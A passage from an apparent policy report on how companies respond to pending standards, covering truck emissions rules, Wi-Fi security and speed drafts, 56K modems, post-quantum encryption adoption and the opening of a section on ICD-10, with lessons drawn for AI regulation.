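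Reporting seems to have had a clearer effect where the law required it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Mandatory Public Reporting Reduced Carbon Dioxide Emission Rates of U.S. Power Plants* reports that companies reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report, most clearly among S&P 500 companies. This may be because a mandatory programme also covers companies with poor records, which would otherwise not report. Again, lower emission rates do not necessarily mean lower total emissions. Still, the contrast with voluntary reporting is a reason not to treat more disclosure before a rule as a substitute for the rule.

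### Trucks bought ahead of stricter standards

Companies that expect a rule to be costly can also try to avoid it, as American truck buyers could legally do by buying trucks before new pollution limits took effect. In 2001 the EPA adopted limits for new diesel truck engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The rule cut the limit on soot and other particles by 90 percent and the limit on nitrogen oxides by more than 90 percent. Trucks already on the road were exempt. The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck at first, while truck makers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Some analysts openly advised companies to buy early.

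Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, estimated how many trucks buyers purchased early, before new standards took effect. Using monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, they modelled normal sales given the size of the economy, oil prices, the year and the season. They compared this estimate with actual sales around July 2007, the date they use for the change in standards. In the seven months before, buyers purchased about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected, in a market that averaged about 14,400. In the seven months after, they purchased about 5,200 fewer a month than expected. The difference between the increase and the drop is within the margin of error, so buyers seem mainly to have changed the timing of their purchases rather than the total number.

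In the journal version, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) put the total at 31,164 trucks, which is the extra sales over seven months. The data don't support a figure that precise. The working paper also tried periods of four to eight months, and its results imply totals between about 11,000 and 44,000. The main difficulty is that oil prices rose by 66 percent in 2007, and the model cannot fully separate their effect from that of the new standards.

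Buying early affected pollution in two opposite ways. A company that bought a truck early would otherwise have bought a cleaner one later, so the early truck polluted more for as long as it stayed in use. But the extra trucks increased competition for freight, which lowered freight prices. The oldest trucks, which cost the most to run, became unprofitable, and their owners retired them sooner. Those trucks were often the dirtiest, so retiring them early reduced pollution. In theory, either effect could be larger.

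The 2018 paper estimated the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared the EPA's forecasts with what had happened by 2022 and found that the agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. Early purchases can explain at most part of that gap, because the comparison also covers how much people drove the trucks, when they scrapped them and how much the engines emitted.

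Other analysts doubt that the standards caused the surge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic* attributes the strong rise in sales before 2007 partly to purchases that companies had put off after the recession of the early 2000s. It also reports no statistical evidence of a slump afterwards. The analysis it relies on, by the consultancy ERM (2022), compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no effect of early buying on jobs in truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014.

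The disagreement is mostly about the comparison. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins considered and rejected light vehicles as a comparison group, because oil prices and the state of the economy affect sales of cars and heavy trucks differently. They also rejected Canada, which adopted the same standards at the same time, and Mexico, which followed soon after, so they had to rely on their model of normal sales. Neither method is fully convincing. But both worked at the Environmental Defense Fund, which generally favours strict pollution rules, so they had no obvious reason to look for a side effect that truck makers could use against such rules. The public advice to buy early also makes it likely that at least some of the surge was a response to the standards.

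Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparable surge before the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards. They point out that the 2007 standards were the most expensive and required technology that many trucking companies didn't know and may not have trusted. But an earlier study they cite, by Lam and Bausell, found that truck production rose by about 20 percent in the six months before the 2002 standards, so the surge before the 2007 standards may be less unusual than it appears.

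Their theory also predicts that buyers will not rush to beat a standard that saves them money. Later US greenhouse gas standards made trucks more expensive but also saved fuel, and the EPA expected the savings to cover the higher price within a few years. Companies therefore had no reason to hurry to buy older models that would cost more to run. The same reasoning applies to AI. The EU's AI Act exempts many high-risk systems already on the market, which gives developers a reason to launch early if the required safeguards mainly protect other people, but much less reason if customers will pay for them.

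### German power companies that invested anyway

Unlike the truck buyers, who knew what the new standard required, power companies in Germany had to make larger and longer-lasting decisions without knowing what future climate rules would be. The EU's emissions trading system, which requires power stations to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, was already in force, but its later terms were unsettled. Those terms could make a new power station much more or less profitable, so by the logic of option value, the companies should have waited.

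Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies did not always postpone investment when regulation was uncertain. Their case study covered companies that generated 80 percent of Germany's power and identified three reasons why some invested: to secure resources that would give them an advantage over competitors, to combine a new investment with assets they already had, and to relieve pressure from society to act on their emissions. *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, describes the first reason as the benefit of investing before slower competitors.

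In terms of the previous section's worked example, each of these reasons raises the cost of waiting or lowers the risk of acting. If a competitor may take a scarce resource, a company that waits a year can lose it for good. An investment that also makes existing assets more valuable can pay off even if the final rules are unfavourable. Public pressure gives a company something to gain from acting, whatever the final rules are.

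The study shows that companies can have good reasons to invest while rules are unsettled, but not how often those reasons outweigh the reasons to wait. It has no comparison group of power companies with settled rules. Power companies' investments are also not necessarily aimed at lowering emissions.

Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with Hsueh's conclusion, in The Regulatory Review, that credible and stable regulation is necessary for voluntary climate action. Her own study can't establish this, because it examined one fairly credible threat and had no weaker one to compare it with. In Lyon and Maxwell's theoretical model, greater uncertainty about a law can increase voluntary action, which also counts against her conclusion. It seems more likely that a credible threat helps but some companies will act without one.

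### Why a pending rule produced different reactions

A pending rule was associated with less investment in the first study, more disclosure in the second and a rush to buy in the third. One reason the results differ is that some of the rules were more settled than others. The truck standard had been final since 2001, and buyers knew its date and its limits. A company can plan to avoid a rule only if it knows when the rule will start and what it will exempt. Many of the federal proposals had no published draft, and about a third of them failed, so a company that rushed to avoid one might have been preparing for a rule that never took effect. The Clean Power Plan had a detailed text, but it was uncertain whether the plan would survive in court.

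The consequences of guessing a rule wrong also differed. A factory built for the wrong rule may be impossible to convert, while a company that publishes its emissions can use the same data under almost any climate policy, or stop publishing it. A trucking company that bought a truck early would soon have needed it anyway. This matches the prediction that companies start with work that is easy to correct or useful under any version of the rule.

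Who would pay for a rule and who would benefit also mattered. Truck buyers would have paid for cleaner engines, while the cleaner air would have benefited everyone else. Buyers could avoid that cost by buying before the rule took effect, and many probably did. Companies that disclosed their emissions could expect immediate goodwill from regulators, investors or customers. Some may also have hoped to pre-empt the rule, though none of these studies can show this.

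Finally, each study could observe only some of what companies did. Truck sales record buyers' decisions, but truck makers had to develop cleaner engines before 2007 to have legal trucks to sell. The same standard therefore led manufacturers to prepare and some of their customers to rush to buy trucks before it took effect. Someone who looked only at sales would conclude that the pending standard had made pollution worse, and would miss the manufacturers' years of early compliance.

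For AI, this suggests looking at the kind of safety work a company starts early, as well as the amount. Publishing a policy or risk report resembles carbon disclosure, because it costs little and the company can revise it when the final standard arrives. Redesigning a system or delaying its release costs more and is harder to undo. A pending standard is therefore likely to produce documents sooner than it produces safer systems, and a researcher who counts only documents could overestimate its effect.

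## Wi-Fi products built to draft standards

Manufacturers have repeatedly sold Wi-Fi products built to unfinished standards, including ones with better encryption in 2003 and faster Wi-Fi from 2006. In both cases, anyone could later check whether the products worked with ones built to the final text. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, writes the Wi-Fi standards, whose numbers all begin with 802.11. A draft needs 75 percent of IEEE members' votes to move forward. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, has independent laboratories test whether products from different companies work together, and products that pass can carry its logo.

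### A replacement for broken encryption

The first Wi-Fi products encrypted traffic with a method called Wired Equivalent Privacy, or WEP. In 2001 cryptographers showed that an eavesdropper who recorded enough traffic could work out a network's key. An IEEE committee was already writing better security rules, which became the standard 802.11i. Members voted on a first draft in April and May 2001, according to the IEEE's ballot records. The second and third drafts followed in March and December 2002, according to slides from the equipment maker Cisco.

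Eastlake (2002) explained on a cryptography mailing list that the IEEE's procedures did not require anyone to show that products built to a draft could work together, so some committee members tried to build part of the draft before the text was final. They found problems and improved the standard by passing fixes back to the committee.

In October 2002 the Alliance announced that it would certify much the same part of the draft under the name Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). Its chairman, Dennis Eaton, expected 802.11i to take about another year, which was "a little too long", according to InternetNews' *WPA*. The standard took 20 months. In March 2003 the committee was still working through more than 2,000 comments, and its tenth draft drew only two in May 2004, as the IEEE (2004) recorded. The title page of the IEEE (2004) standard gives the approval date as 24 June 2004, though the Wi-Fi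 Alliance (2004) gives it as 29 July. WPA products had been on sale for more than a year by either date.

WPA took three main things from the draft:

- a way to check users' identities before letting them onto the network
- protection against replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again
- an encryption scheme called TKIP

When the Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) certified the first products, it explained that Wi-Fi Protected Access left out direct connections between devices, a new cipher, and a feature that lets a device identify itself to the next access point before moving there.

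Old hardware could run WPA because TKIP used RC4, the cipher that existing chips already ran for WEP. WEP's main fault was that it made each packet's RC4 key by joining one long-lived key to a short number that changed with each packet. The resulting keys were similar enough to reveal the long-lived key. TKIP mixed a new key for every packet and added a check for tampering. Manufacturers could make these changes through software, and the Wi-Fi Alliance expected most to offer updates for products already in use. AES, the new cipher in 802.11i, needed more computing power than many older products had.

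To stay compatible, WPA kept RC4 and used a check for tampering that was simple enough for slow processors. The designers knew the check was weak, so they made a network shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries in quick succession, which gave attackers a way to interrupt service. In March 2005 the Wi-Fi Alliance (2005) stated that WPA remained secure and that its successor did not fix any flaw in it. That was defensible at the time, but in 2008 researchers found a way to decrypt short packets and insert a few forged ones. The IEEE classed TKIP as obsolete in its 2012 revision of the standard.

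The Wi-Fi Alliance certified nine products for Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) in April 2003, several of them reference designs for other manufacturers. By February 2004 it had certified over 175, from more than 40 companies, according to the Alliance's *Wi-Fi Protected Access Security Sees Strong Adoption* (2004). But the Alliance had made WPA a condition of all new certifications in September 2003, which meant that many of these companies had to adopt it to get the Alliance's logo. No law required the logo, so this safety work was voluntary only in the legal sense.

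Before WPA became compulsory in September 2003, newly certified products without it probably outnumbered those with it, although the Alliance reported "very rapid adoption" in that period. The Alliance's total of certified Wi-Fi products of all kinds rose from about 650 in April 2003 to about 1,000 in February 2004. At most about half of the new products can have had WPA, and most of the rest must have been certified before September. These totals are rounded, and they leave out older products that received WPA through a software update.

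The February 2004 announcement also mentioned that a fuller version, WPA2, would arrive in the middle of the year. The Alliance's managing director added that "users need not wait for WPA2", perhaps because he feared that buyers would hold back, as DVD buyers seem to have done after DIVX was announced. Wi-Fi buyers had less reason to wait, because WPA2 equipment would also work with WPA. The Alliance certified the first WPA2 products in September 2004, soon after the IEEE approved 802.11i. Companies had nearly 600 products certified before WPA2 became compulsory in 2006, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products*. That is better evidence of companies' willingness than the WPA count, but by then the standard was final and they no longer risked having to redo the work.

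The pending standard probably led to better security sooner in this case. Without a draft to borrow from, the Alliance would have had to design a fix from scratch or leave each manufacturer to invent its own. But customers already knew that WEP had failed, which gave manufacturers a strong commercial reason to act. They would not have had the same reason to add a safeguard against a danger that customers had never heard of.

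### Faster Wi-Fi before the standard was final

The second episode concerned Wi-Fi speed, not safety, but it provides clearer evidence on whether early work survived. An IEEE group began work on a faster standard, 802.11n, in September 2003, according to IT World Canada (2009). By October 2004, Belkin was selling a "pre-11n" access point, a device that connects a wireless network to a wired one.

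Belkin could not have built it to a draft, because no draft existed yet. That autumn the group was considering 32 proposals, four of them complete, according to the IEEE (2009). In 2005 one proposal beat its rivals but twice failed to win the required 75 percent of the vote, so the group reinstated the others. The rival camps then merged their designs, and the group unanimously adopted the result in January 2006.

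It is unclear how many "pre-n" products later reached full speed with equipment built to the final standard. Their makers knew the likely general approach, sending several streams of data at once through several antennas, but had to guess the details. The products could generally fall back on an older Wi-Fi standard, so if the maker guessed wrong, the buyer could still have connected, but without the extra speed.

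The first full draft failed its ballot in spring 2006, but companies sold products based on it. In August, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2006) cited forecasts that tens of millions of pre-standard devices would ship in 2007. It responded to the early sales by deciding to certify products in two phases, first against a draft and later against the final standard.

Draft 2.0 passed in March 2007 with 83 percent of the vote, although members submitted 3,076 comments with their ballots, nearly half of them editorial. Product testing began that June. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 802.11n draft 2.0* (2007) called the draft stable, which was a strong claim with so many comments open. The tests covered most of the draft's mandatory features, such as the use of two data streams, and checked that new products did not disrupt older networks. Products also had to pass security tests, so customers who wanted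 only more speed also got better encryption.

Many manufacturers planned to offer software upgrades to the final standard, but the Alliance's marketing director told InternetNews' *11n* that the Alliance would not guarantee these would work. Anyone who bought a draft-n product in 2007 was still taking a risk.

The IEEE then postponed the standard repeatedly. The table shows the standard's timetable alongside the number of certified products, using figures from the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Press Releases*, Wi-Fi Alliance (2008) and Wi-Fi Alliance (2009).

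| Date | When the IEEE expected to finish | Certified draft-n products |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Approval in early 2008 | None yet |
| September 2007 | Publication in October 2008 | Over 95 |
| June 2008 | Publication in July 2009 | 325 |
| July 2009 | Approval in September 2009 | Over 600 |

The number of Wi-Fi products kept rising despite repeated short postponements of the standard, which should encourage waiting by the reasoning in the earlier worked example. The firm in that example lost little by waiting a year, whereas a Wi-Fi manufacturer that waited would have lost sales to competitors every month. Certification also made it less likely that the manufacturer's products would be incompatible with the final standard.

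Products certified to the draft were compatible with the final standard. Two months before approval, the Alliance announced that it would keep its basic requirements and add tests only for some optional features. Products already certified could carry the final logo without retesting. The IEEE approved 802.11n on 11 September 2009. InternetNews' *802.11n* (2009) reported that it was compatible with earlier drafts, and ITPro's *IEEE finally certifies next-gen 802.11n wireless standard* reported that owners of draft 2.0 hardware could expect no problems with the new equipment. The Alliance had an interest in declaring its programme a success, but customers would soon have noticed if their old and new devices could not connect.

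The final standard stayed compatible with draft 2.0 probably both because the draft was already good enough and because early sales had made it hard to change. Many of the people who vote on Wi-Fi standards work for equipment makers, and they had little reason to support a change that would make their employers' products incompatible. If so, companies that acted early correctly predicted the final text and, through their sales, made that outcome more likely. This is convenient for manufacturers, but in a safety standard it could make a weak draft requirement hard to strengthen once many firms have met it.

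Sales figures for draft-n products are less reliable than the certification counts, though those counts cover models, not devices sold. In June 2008 the Alliance expected nearly half of the Wi-Fi chipsets sold that year to follow the draft. A year later it cited a forecast of 45 percent for 2009. Unless the two forecasts measured different things, the first was too high.

### Two incompatible 56K modems

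Early products can also delay adoption if they follow competing designs. In early 1997, when most home users reached the internet by modem over a telephone line, two groups of companies introduced modems that could receive 56 kilobits per second. The two designs performed equally well but did not work together. A customer whose internet provider used the other design got only about 33 kilobits per second, little better than an older modem. Sales were disappointing, and both sides turned to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards. It issued a common standard, V.90, in early 1998, and sales rose sharply.

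In *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006) found that internet providers were less likely to adopt a design that more of their competitors had adopted, even though each design became more useful as more people adopted it. Providers therefore did not settle the contest themselves by following the majority.

Providers may gain by supporting different modems. If every provider in a town supports the same modem, customers can switch freely and providers must compete on price. A provider that picks the less common design has fewer rivals for the people who own that modem. But customers then risk buying the wrong modem, so they have good reason to wait.

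Sales jumped after V.90, but internet use was also growing quickly, so the jump does not prove that the split had caused the earlier weakness. Still, the providers' behaviour suggests the market would not soon have agreed on one design without outside help. The Wi-Fi market could have split in the same way in 2005, when rival camps were backing different versions of 802.11n, but there was only one draft by the time the Alliance began certifying products.

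### What buyers could check

The Wi-Fi record does not necessarily show that releasing the stable part of a draft is enough to get firms to start work, because Wi-Fi manufacturers also had customers who would find out if a product did not work. Someone whose new laptop cannot connect to the router knows at once and can return it.

Customers could look for the Alliance's logo before buying. A Gartner analyst quoted in Electronic Design's *Wi-Fi Alliance will certify 802.11n products* (2007) expected certification to end manufacturers' "uncertain claims" that their products followed the draft. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Certifications Grow Rapidly*, many products failed the Alliance's tests on the first attempt, even though their makers wanted them to work with other companies' products.

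The tests were much less informative about security. The Alliance had certified products since 2000, when WEP was their standard encryption, and those products could connect to each other while using a method that attackers could break. Customers could not see the weaknesses in WPA either. It took cryptographers to find them, and it helped that the designs were public and a successful attack was easy to recognise.

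Flaws in most AI safety measures, like weak Wi-Fi encryption, are harder for customers to notice than a failed connection. The employer in the earlier example may never learn that its screening software rejects good applicants. Outside testers can look for such errors, but they may lack access to the system's design or training data and may disagree about what counts as a failure. A developer could therefore follow a draft standard badly and still keep its customers for years, while one that follows it well may get little credit.

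The Wi-Fi experience is a better guide when a safety measure has to work with other companies' products. For example, a hidden label that marks an image as AI-generated is useful only if other companies' software can read it. Developers could build such labels to a draft format and test them on each other's systems, much as the Wi-Fi engineers did in 2002. They could also easily correct mistakes in an AI system that runs on their own servers, but not in copies that other people have already downloaded.

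## Quantum-resistant encryption before and after the final standards

Companies that adopted quantum-resistant encryption early could not test it the way Wi-Fi buyers could test whether two devices connected, because the attack it guards against is not yet possible. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can, and a large enough one would break the methods that most websites use to set up secure connections. Existing machines are far too small. But in 2025 the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a common type of key fell from about 20 million to under one million, according to *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) by Cloudflare, which runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors.

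The threat already matters because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If a spy records a patient's file that a hospital sends in 2026, and a quantum computer can decrypt it in 2040, the file stays secret for only 14 years. Switching to better encryption in 2039 would not protect the recorded copy.

A secure web connection also needs a digital signature, which proves that the visitor has reached the real website. A future quantum computer could forge these signatures too, but it couldn't be used to impersonate a website in a connection that has already ended. Companies therefore have less reason to hurry with signatures than with encryption.

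### A standard pending for more than seven years

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also writes guidance on AI, ran a public competition to find quantum-resistant replacements for existing encryption. It issued the formal call on 20 December 2016 and set a deadline of 30 November 2017, according to its timeline. Cryptographers submitted 82 algorithms, of which 69 were complete. NIST chose four in July 2022 and published drafts of three standards in August 2023, according to Encryption Consulting. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* dates the final versions to 13 August 2024, and the US Department of Commerce (2024) made them effective the next day.

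One of the three standards, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. It is a revised version of a candidate called Kyber. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures. NIST is still working on the standard for its fourth choice, Falcon.

A company that picked one of the 69 complete submissions at random in 2017 would have had a one-in-17 chance of picking a winner. Experts could do better, but even they mostly guessed wrong.

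### Candidate algorithms on live traffic

In July 2016, five months before the formal call, Google began using an algorithm called NewHope in some connections between its Chrome browser and its own servers. One aim was to encourage cryptographers to attack that family of algorithms, according to *CECPQ1 results* (2016), a post on ImperialViolet, a Google engineer's blog. The experiment ended that November.

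In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested two more candidates, NTRU-HRSS and SIKE. Cloudflare's *Towards Post-Quantum Cryptography in TLS* explains that the companies were well placed to do so because Google had the browser and Cloudflare had a large network of servers. Chrome offered one group of users NTRU-HRSS, another SIKE and a control group neither (ImperialViolet, 2019), so engineers could compare how quickly connections started.

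NIST chose none of these three algorithms. Google and Cloudflare lost little by guessing wrong, because they always combined the new algorithm with a conventional one, an arrangement called a *hybrid*. The conventional half is usually X25519, an elliptic-curve method that cryptographers trust against ordinary computers. A hybrid connection today works like this:

1. The browser creates two temporary pairs of keys, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM. It keeps the private keys and sends the server both public keys.
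2. The server uses X25519 to work out a secret, A. It uses the browser's ML-KEM public key to produce another secret, B, in a locked form that only the browser can open. It sends back its own X25519 public key and the locked B.
3. The browser works out A and unlocks B.
4. Both sides mix A and B into a single key and use it to encrypt the page with an ordinary cipher, which quantum computers are not expected to break.

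An eavesdropper who records all this needs both A and B to read the page. The table shows what happens to the recording if one of the algorithms fails.

| Event | X25519 alone | New algorithm alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer breaks X25519 | Readable | Secret | Secret |
| An ordinary computer breaks the new algorithm | Secret until a quantum computer exists | Readable | Secret until a quantum computer exists |
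| Both happen | Readable | Readable | Readable |

In 2022 researchers completely broke SIKE using an ordinary computer. If Google and Cloudflare had used SIKE alone, anyone who recorded the experiment's traffic in 2019 could now read it. Because they had used a hybrid, an attacker would still have to break X25519. The users lost the extra protection against quantum computers but were no worse off than if the experiment had never happened. This was a mild test of the hybrid, since SIKE failed about three years after the experiment and, according to Cloudflare, only people with pre-release versions of Chrome had taken part. *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (Ristic, 2026) notes that it still strengthened the case for hybrids.

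An AI developer could sometimes do the same by running a safeguard from a draft standard alongside its existing one. If a chatbot's answer must pass both an old filter and a new one, a faulty new filter can't let through anything the old one would have stopped. But the new filter may block harmless answers, so this kind of hybrid has a bigger downside than adding a second encryption algorithm. The approach doesn't work if the draft requires the developer to replace the old safeguard.

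The 2019 experiment also revealed a problem unrelated to NIST. NTRU-HRSS has large keys, so the browser's first message no longer fitted in a single network packet. Some network equipment could not handle a first message split across packets, and a small but significant share of connections failed. Cloudflare believes that without this problem, Chrome would probably have adopted quantum-resistant encryption widely five years earlier. That is one company's guess about another's plans, and Google might have hesitated anyway while NIST was undecided. But if Cloudflare is right, faulty equipment held Chrome back more than the pending standard did.

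### Moving from the draft to the final algorithm

Cloudflare turned on Kyber for nearly all its customers in October 2022, three months after NIST chose it and almost two years before the final standard. Chrome turned it on for 10 percent of desktop users in November 2023 and for all of them by default in March 2024.

When NIST published ML-KEM, these companies had to replace Kyber. They had given the early version a name ending in "Draft00" so browsers and servers could tell it from later ones. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. A company could therefore add ML-KEM in a software update without waiting for everyone else. If the browser and server had no new method in common, they used X25519 and the page still loaded. Replacing Kyber took little extra work because browser makers update their software every few weeks anyway.

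The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical rules, still had to standardize how web connections should use ML-KEM in a hybrid. It published the last of the necessary documents only in August 2026, according to Ristic. By then, about 71 percent of people's connections to Cloudflare used the method. The companies had needed an agreed design and an official identifier for it, and both existed long before the formal text.

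Early work on signatures caused more trouble. As with draft Wi-Fi products, early adopters made the final text harder to improve. An ML-DSA private key can be stored as a short "seed" or in a longer form computed from it. Nearly everyone at the IETF agreed that the seed was better, but some suppliers had already created keys without keeping the seeds, so the IETF allowed the seed, the long form or both together. Settling this and one other choice took almost a year.

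### Those who waited

In National Security Memorandum 10, signed in May 2022, President Biden told civilian agencies not to buy commercial quantum-resistant products for their working systems until NIST had published its first standards, but encouraged them to test such products in the meantime. That July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly advised other organisations to test the new algorithms in a laboratory but wait for the standards' official release before using them in live systems.

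This advice was sensible for equipment that an agency could not easily change later, but probably too cautious for web encryption. A hybrid would have carried little risk there, and any sensitive traffic that spies recorded during those two years remains exposed. Since the advice allowed testing, an agency that followed it fully could at least have found incompatible equipment early, like the firm in Tewari's model that runs a pilot first.

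Purchasing policy has since reversed. An executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). CISA now advises buying only quantum-resistant products for categories where these are widely available, such as web browsers and cloud services. New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

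Outside government, the clearest sign of delay is the gap between browsers and the servers behind Cloudflare's network. A visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, which then connects separately to the website's own computer, called the origin server. The table combines Cloudflare's figures with later ones that Ristic reports.

| Date | People's connections to Cloudflare using quantum-resistant encryption | Origin servers supporting it |
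|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.8% | About 0.5% |
| October 2025 | Just over 50% | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | About 71% | About 11% |

GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the latest figure for people's connections as 73 percent in December 2026. The two columns are only roughly comparable because Cloudflare measures them in different units, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). Both columns also cover only Cloudflare's network. A scan of the 100,000 most popular web domains found that 39 percent supported the new encryption in September 2025, up from 28 percent six months earlier.

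The rise among browsers reflects decisions by a handful of companies. Google turned on the new encryption in Chrome on Android in November 2024, three months after the final standard, and Mozilla did the same in Firefox on desktop computers that month. Apple followed in autumn 2025. Users only had to install updates. The timing suggests that some browser makers were waiting for the final text, but Apple can't have been waiting only for that, since it took more than a year after the text appeared.

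Thousands of organisations run the origin servers, and many probably never decided to wait for a standard but used whatever their software offered. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, turned on ML-KEM by default in April 2025, and support among origin servers started to grow that year. A final standard may therefore reach most organisations indirectly, when the few people who maintain shared software act on it.

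### Signatures and devices that cannot change

Quantum-resistant signatures are far behind encryption in adoption, even though NIST published standards for both on the same day. In October 2025, no public website was using a quantum-resistant certificate, the signed file that proves a site's identity. The new signatures are much larger than the old ones, and a first visit to a website can involve five of them. Using ML-DSA for all five would add about 15 kilobytes to every new connection, compared with a little over 2 kilobytes for ML-KEM. Cloudflare found that even 9 extra kilobytes would slow the start of a connection by about 15 percent.

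A website can't fix this alone. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, need new hardware and audits, and browser makers must agree to trust the resulting certificates. Cloudflare and Chrome have tested a smaller kind of certificate, which Cloudflare plans to start issuing in early 2027.

Embedded devices, such as the controllers inside industrial machines, can stay in use for decades. Some check the signature on each software update using an algorithm that the maker can't replace after the sale. If the maker waits for a better algorithm, every device it sells in the meantime keeps the old one. To address this, NIST approved two older signature methods in October 2020, almost four years before its main standards. It recommended them for devices with long lives and no way to update, but not for general use, as Quijano-Nguyen explains on Intel's website. With these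 methods, each signature uses up part of the key, and accidentally using the same part twice may let an attacker forge signatures. A manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can track which parts it has used more easily than a busy website can.

The size of ML-DSA signatures also led NIST to look for more signature algorithms. Cryptographers submitted 40 candidates in 2023, and by February 2024 others had completely broken ten. HAWK, which promised small signatures, remained a candidate until the third round in 2026.

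HAWK relied on the difficulty of finding the shortest line between two points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Known methods take exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows. Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that a hidden symmetry lets an attacker work in a much smaller grid. For a version of HAWK with *n* = 512, the attacker has to solve the problem in 257 dimensions, which roughly halves the size of the hardest step. If an attack had needed 2¹²⁸ operations, halving the exponent would leave 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

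Both researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos Preview helped find the attack. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their candidate on 29 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and nobody had deployed it. A manufacturer that had built it permanently into devices would have had to replace them or leave them with weakened signatures. A hybrid would have kept the conventional protection, but not the protection against quantum computers that the manufacturer had paid for.

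Companies could hold off on HAWK and still adopt quantum-resistant signatures, because ML-DSA was already final. Cloudflare advises companies to use ML-DSA for now while NIST assesses the newer candidates. Otherwise they could wait indefinitely, since a better algorithm will nearly always be in development.

A final standard can also turn out to be weaker than expected. In late November or early December 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results that slightly weaken the case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. Still, the results support keeping X25519 alongside ML-KEM. The US National Security Agency dislikes such hybrids and prefers ML-KEM alone, which Ristic reports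 has caused a lasting dispute at the IETF.

### Why some moved and others didn't

Companies moved early where they could reverse a mistake with a software update, but control over both ends of a connection also mattered. The owners of most origin servers could have updated their software too, and didn't. In 2023, before NIST's standards were final, Cloudflare told every engineering team to stop what it was doing and upgrade the connections inside its own network, an order it couldn't give its customers. Cloudflare calls this work by far its biggest job in the transition, yet it upgraded most of those connections.

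Where no company controls both ends of a connection, a shared design can partly make up for that. Web companies agreed on a single hybrid. Makers of equipment for IPsec, which links office networks, had no standard that worked across products, and several sold incompatible versions. Cloudflare says this delayed the change by years, much as rival 56K modems held back buyers in 1997. IPsec also often runs on specialised hardware, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the missing standard from that of slow equipment replacement.

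Purchasing rules also gave suppliers to the US government a reason to wait for the final standards. Agencies generally buy encryption products that have passed an official validation programme, and a supplier that changes its product to follow a draft may have to repeat validation for the final text. Cloudflare has complained for years that the programme is slow. It sells quantum-resistant services, so it benefits from criticising delay, but the June 2026 executive order also directed NIST to speed the programme up.

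The final standards removed one reason to wait, but many organisations still felt no urgency. More than two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still expected to take several more years to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic (2026) then announced, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, that both companies had found their unreleased AI models could expose weaknesses in some of the conventional cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The two companies now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its target from 2029 to 2027, also citing AI-assisted research. NIST's standards had not changed, but the expected harm from not adopting them had risen.

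## The repeated postponement of a US medical coding standard

The US government twice postponed ICD-10, a medical coding standard whose text was already final, so organisations knew what they would have to do but not when. ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. American hospitals and doctors use its codes to record diagnoses and procedures, and insurers use them to decide what to pay. An industry group surveyed organisations throughout the delays, which gives some evidence of how they reacted to each change of date, although ICD-10 is not a safety standard.

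### What the switch required

The previous US version, ICD-9, had just under 14,000 diagnosis codes, and the new one has about 69,000, according to *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*. The number of hospital procedure codes rose from about 4,000 to about 72,000, according to *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*. Many old codes had no single equivalent. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of bills in Illinois in which 36 percent of the translations between old and new diagnosis codes were ambiguous or complex. Staff therefore needed training to choose the right code, and doctors had to write more detailed notes.

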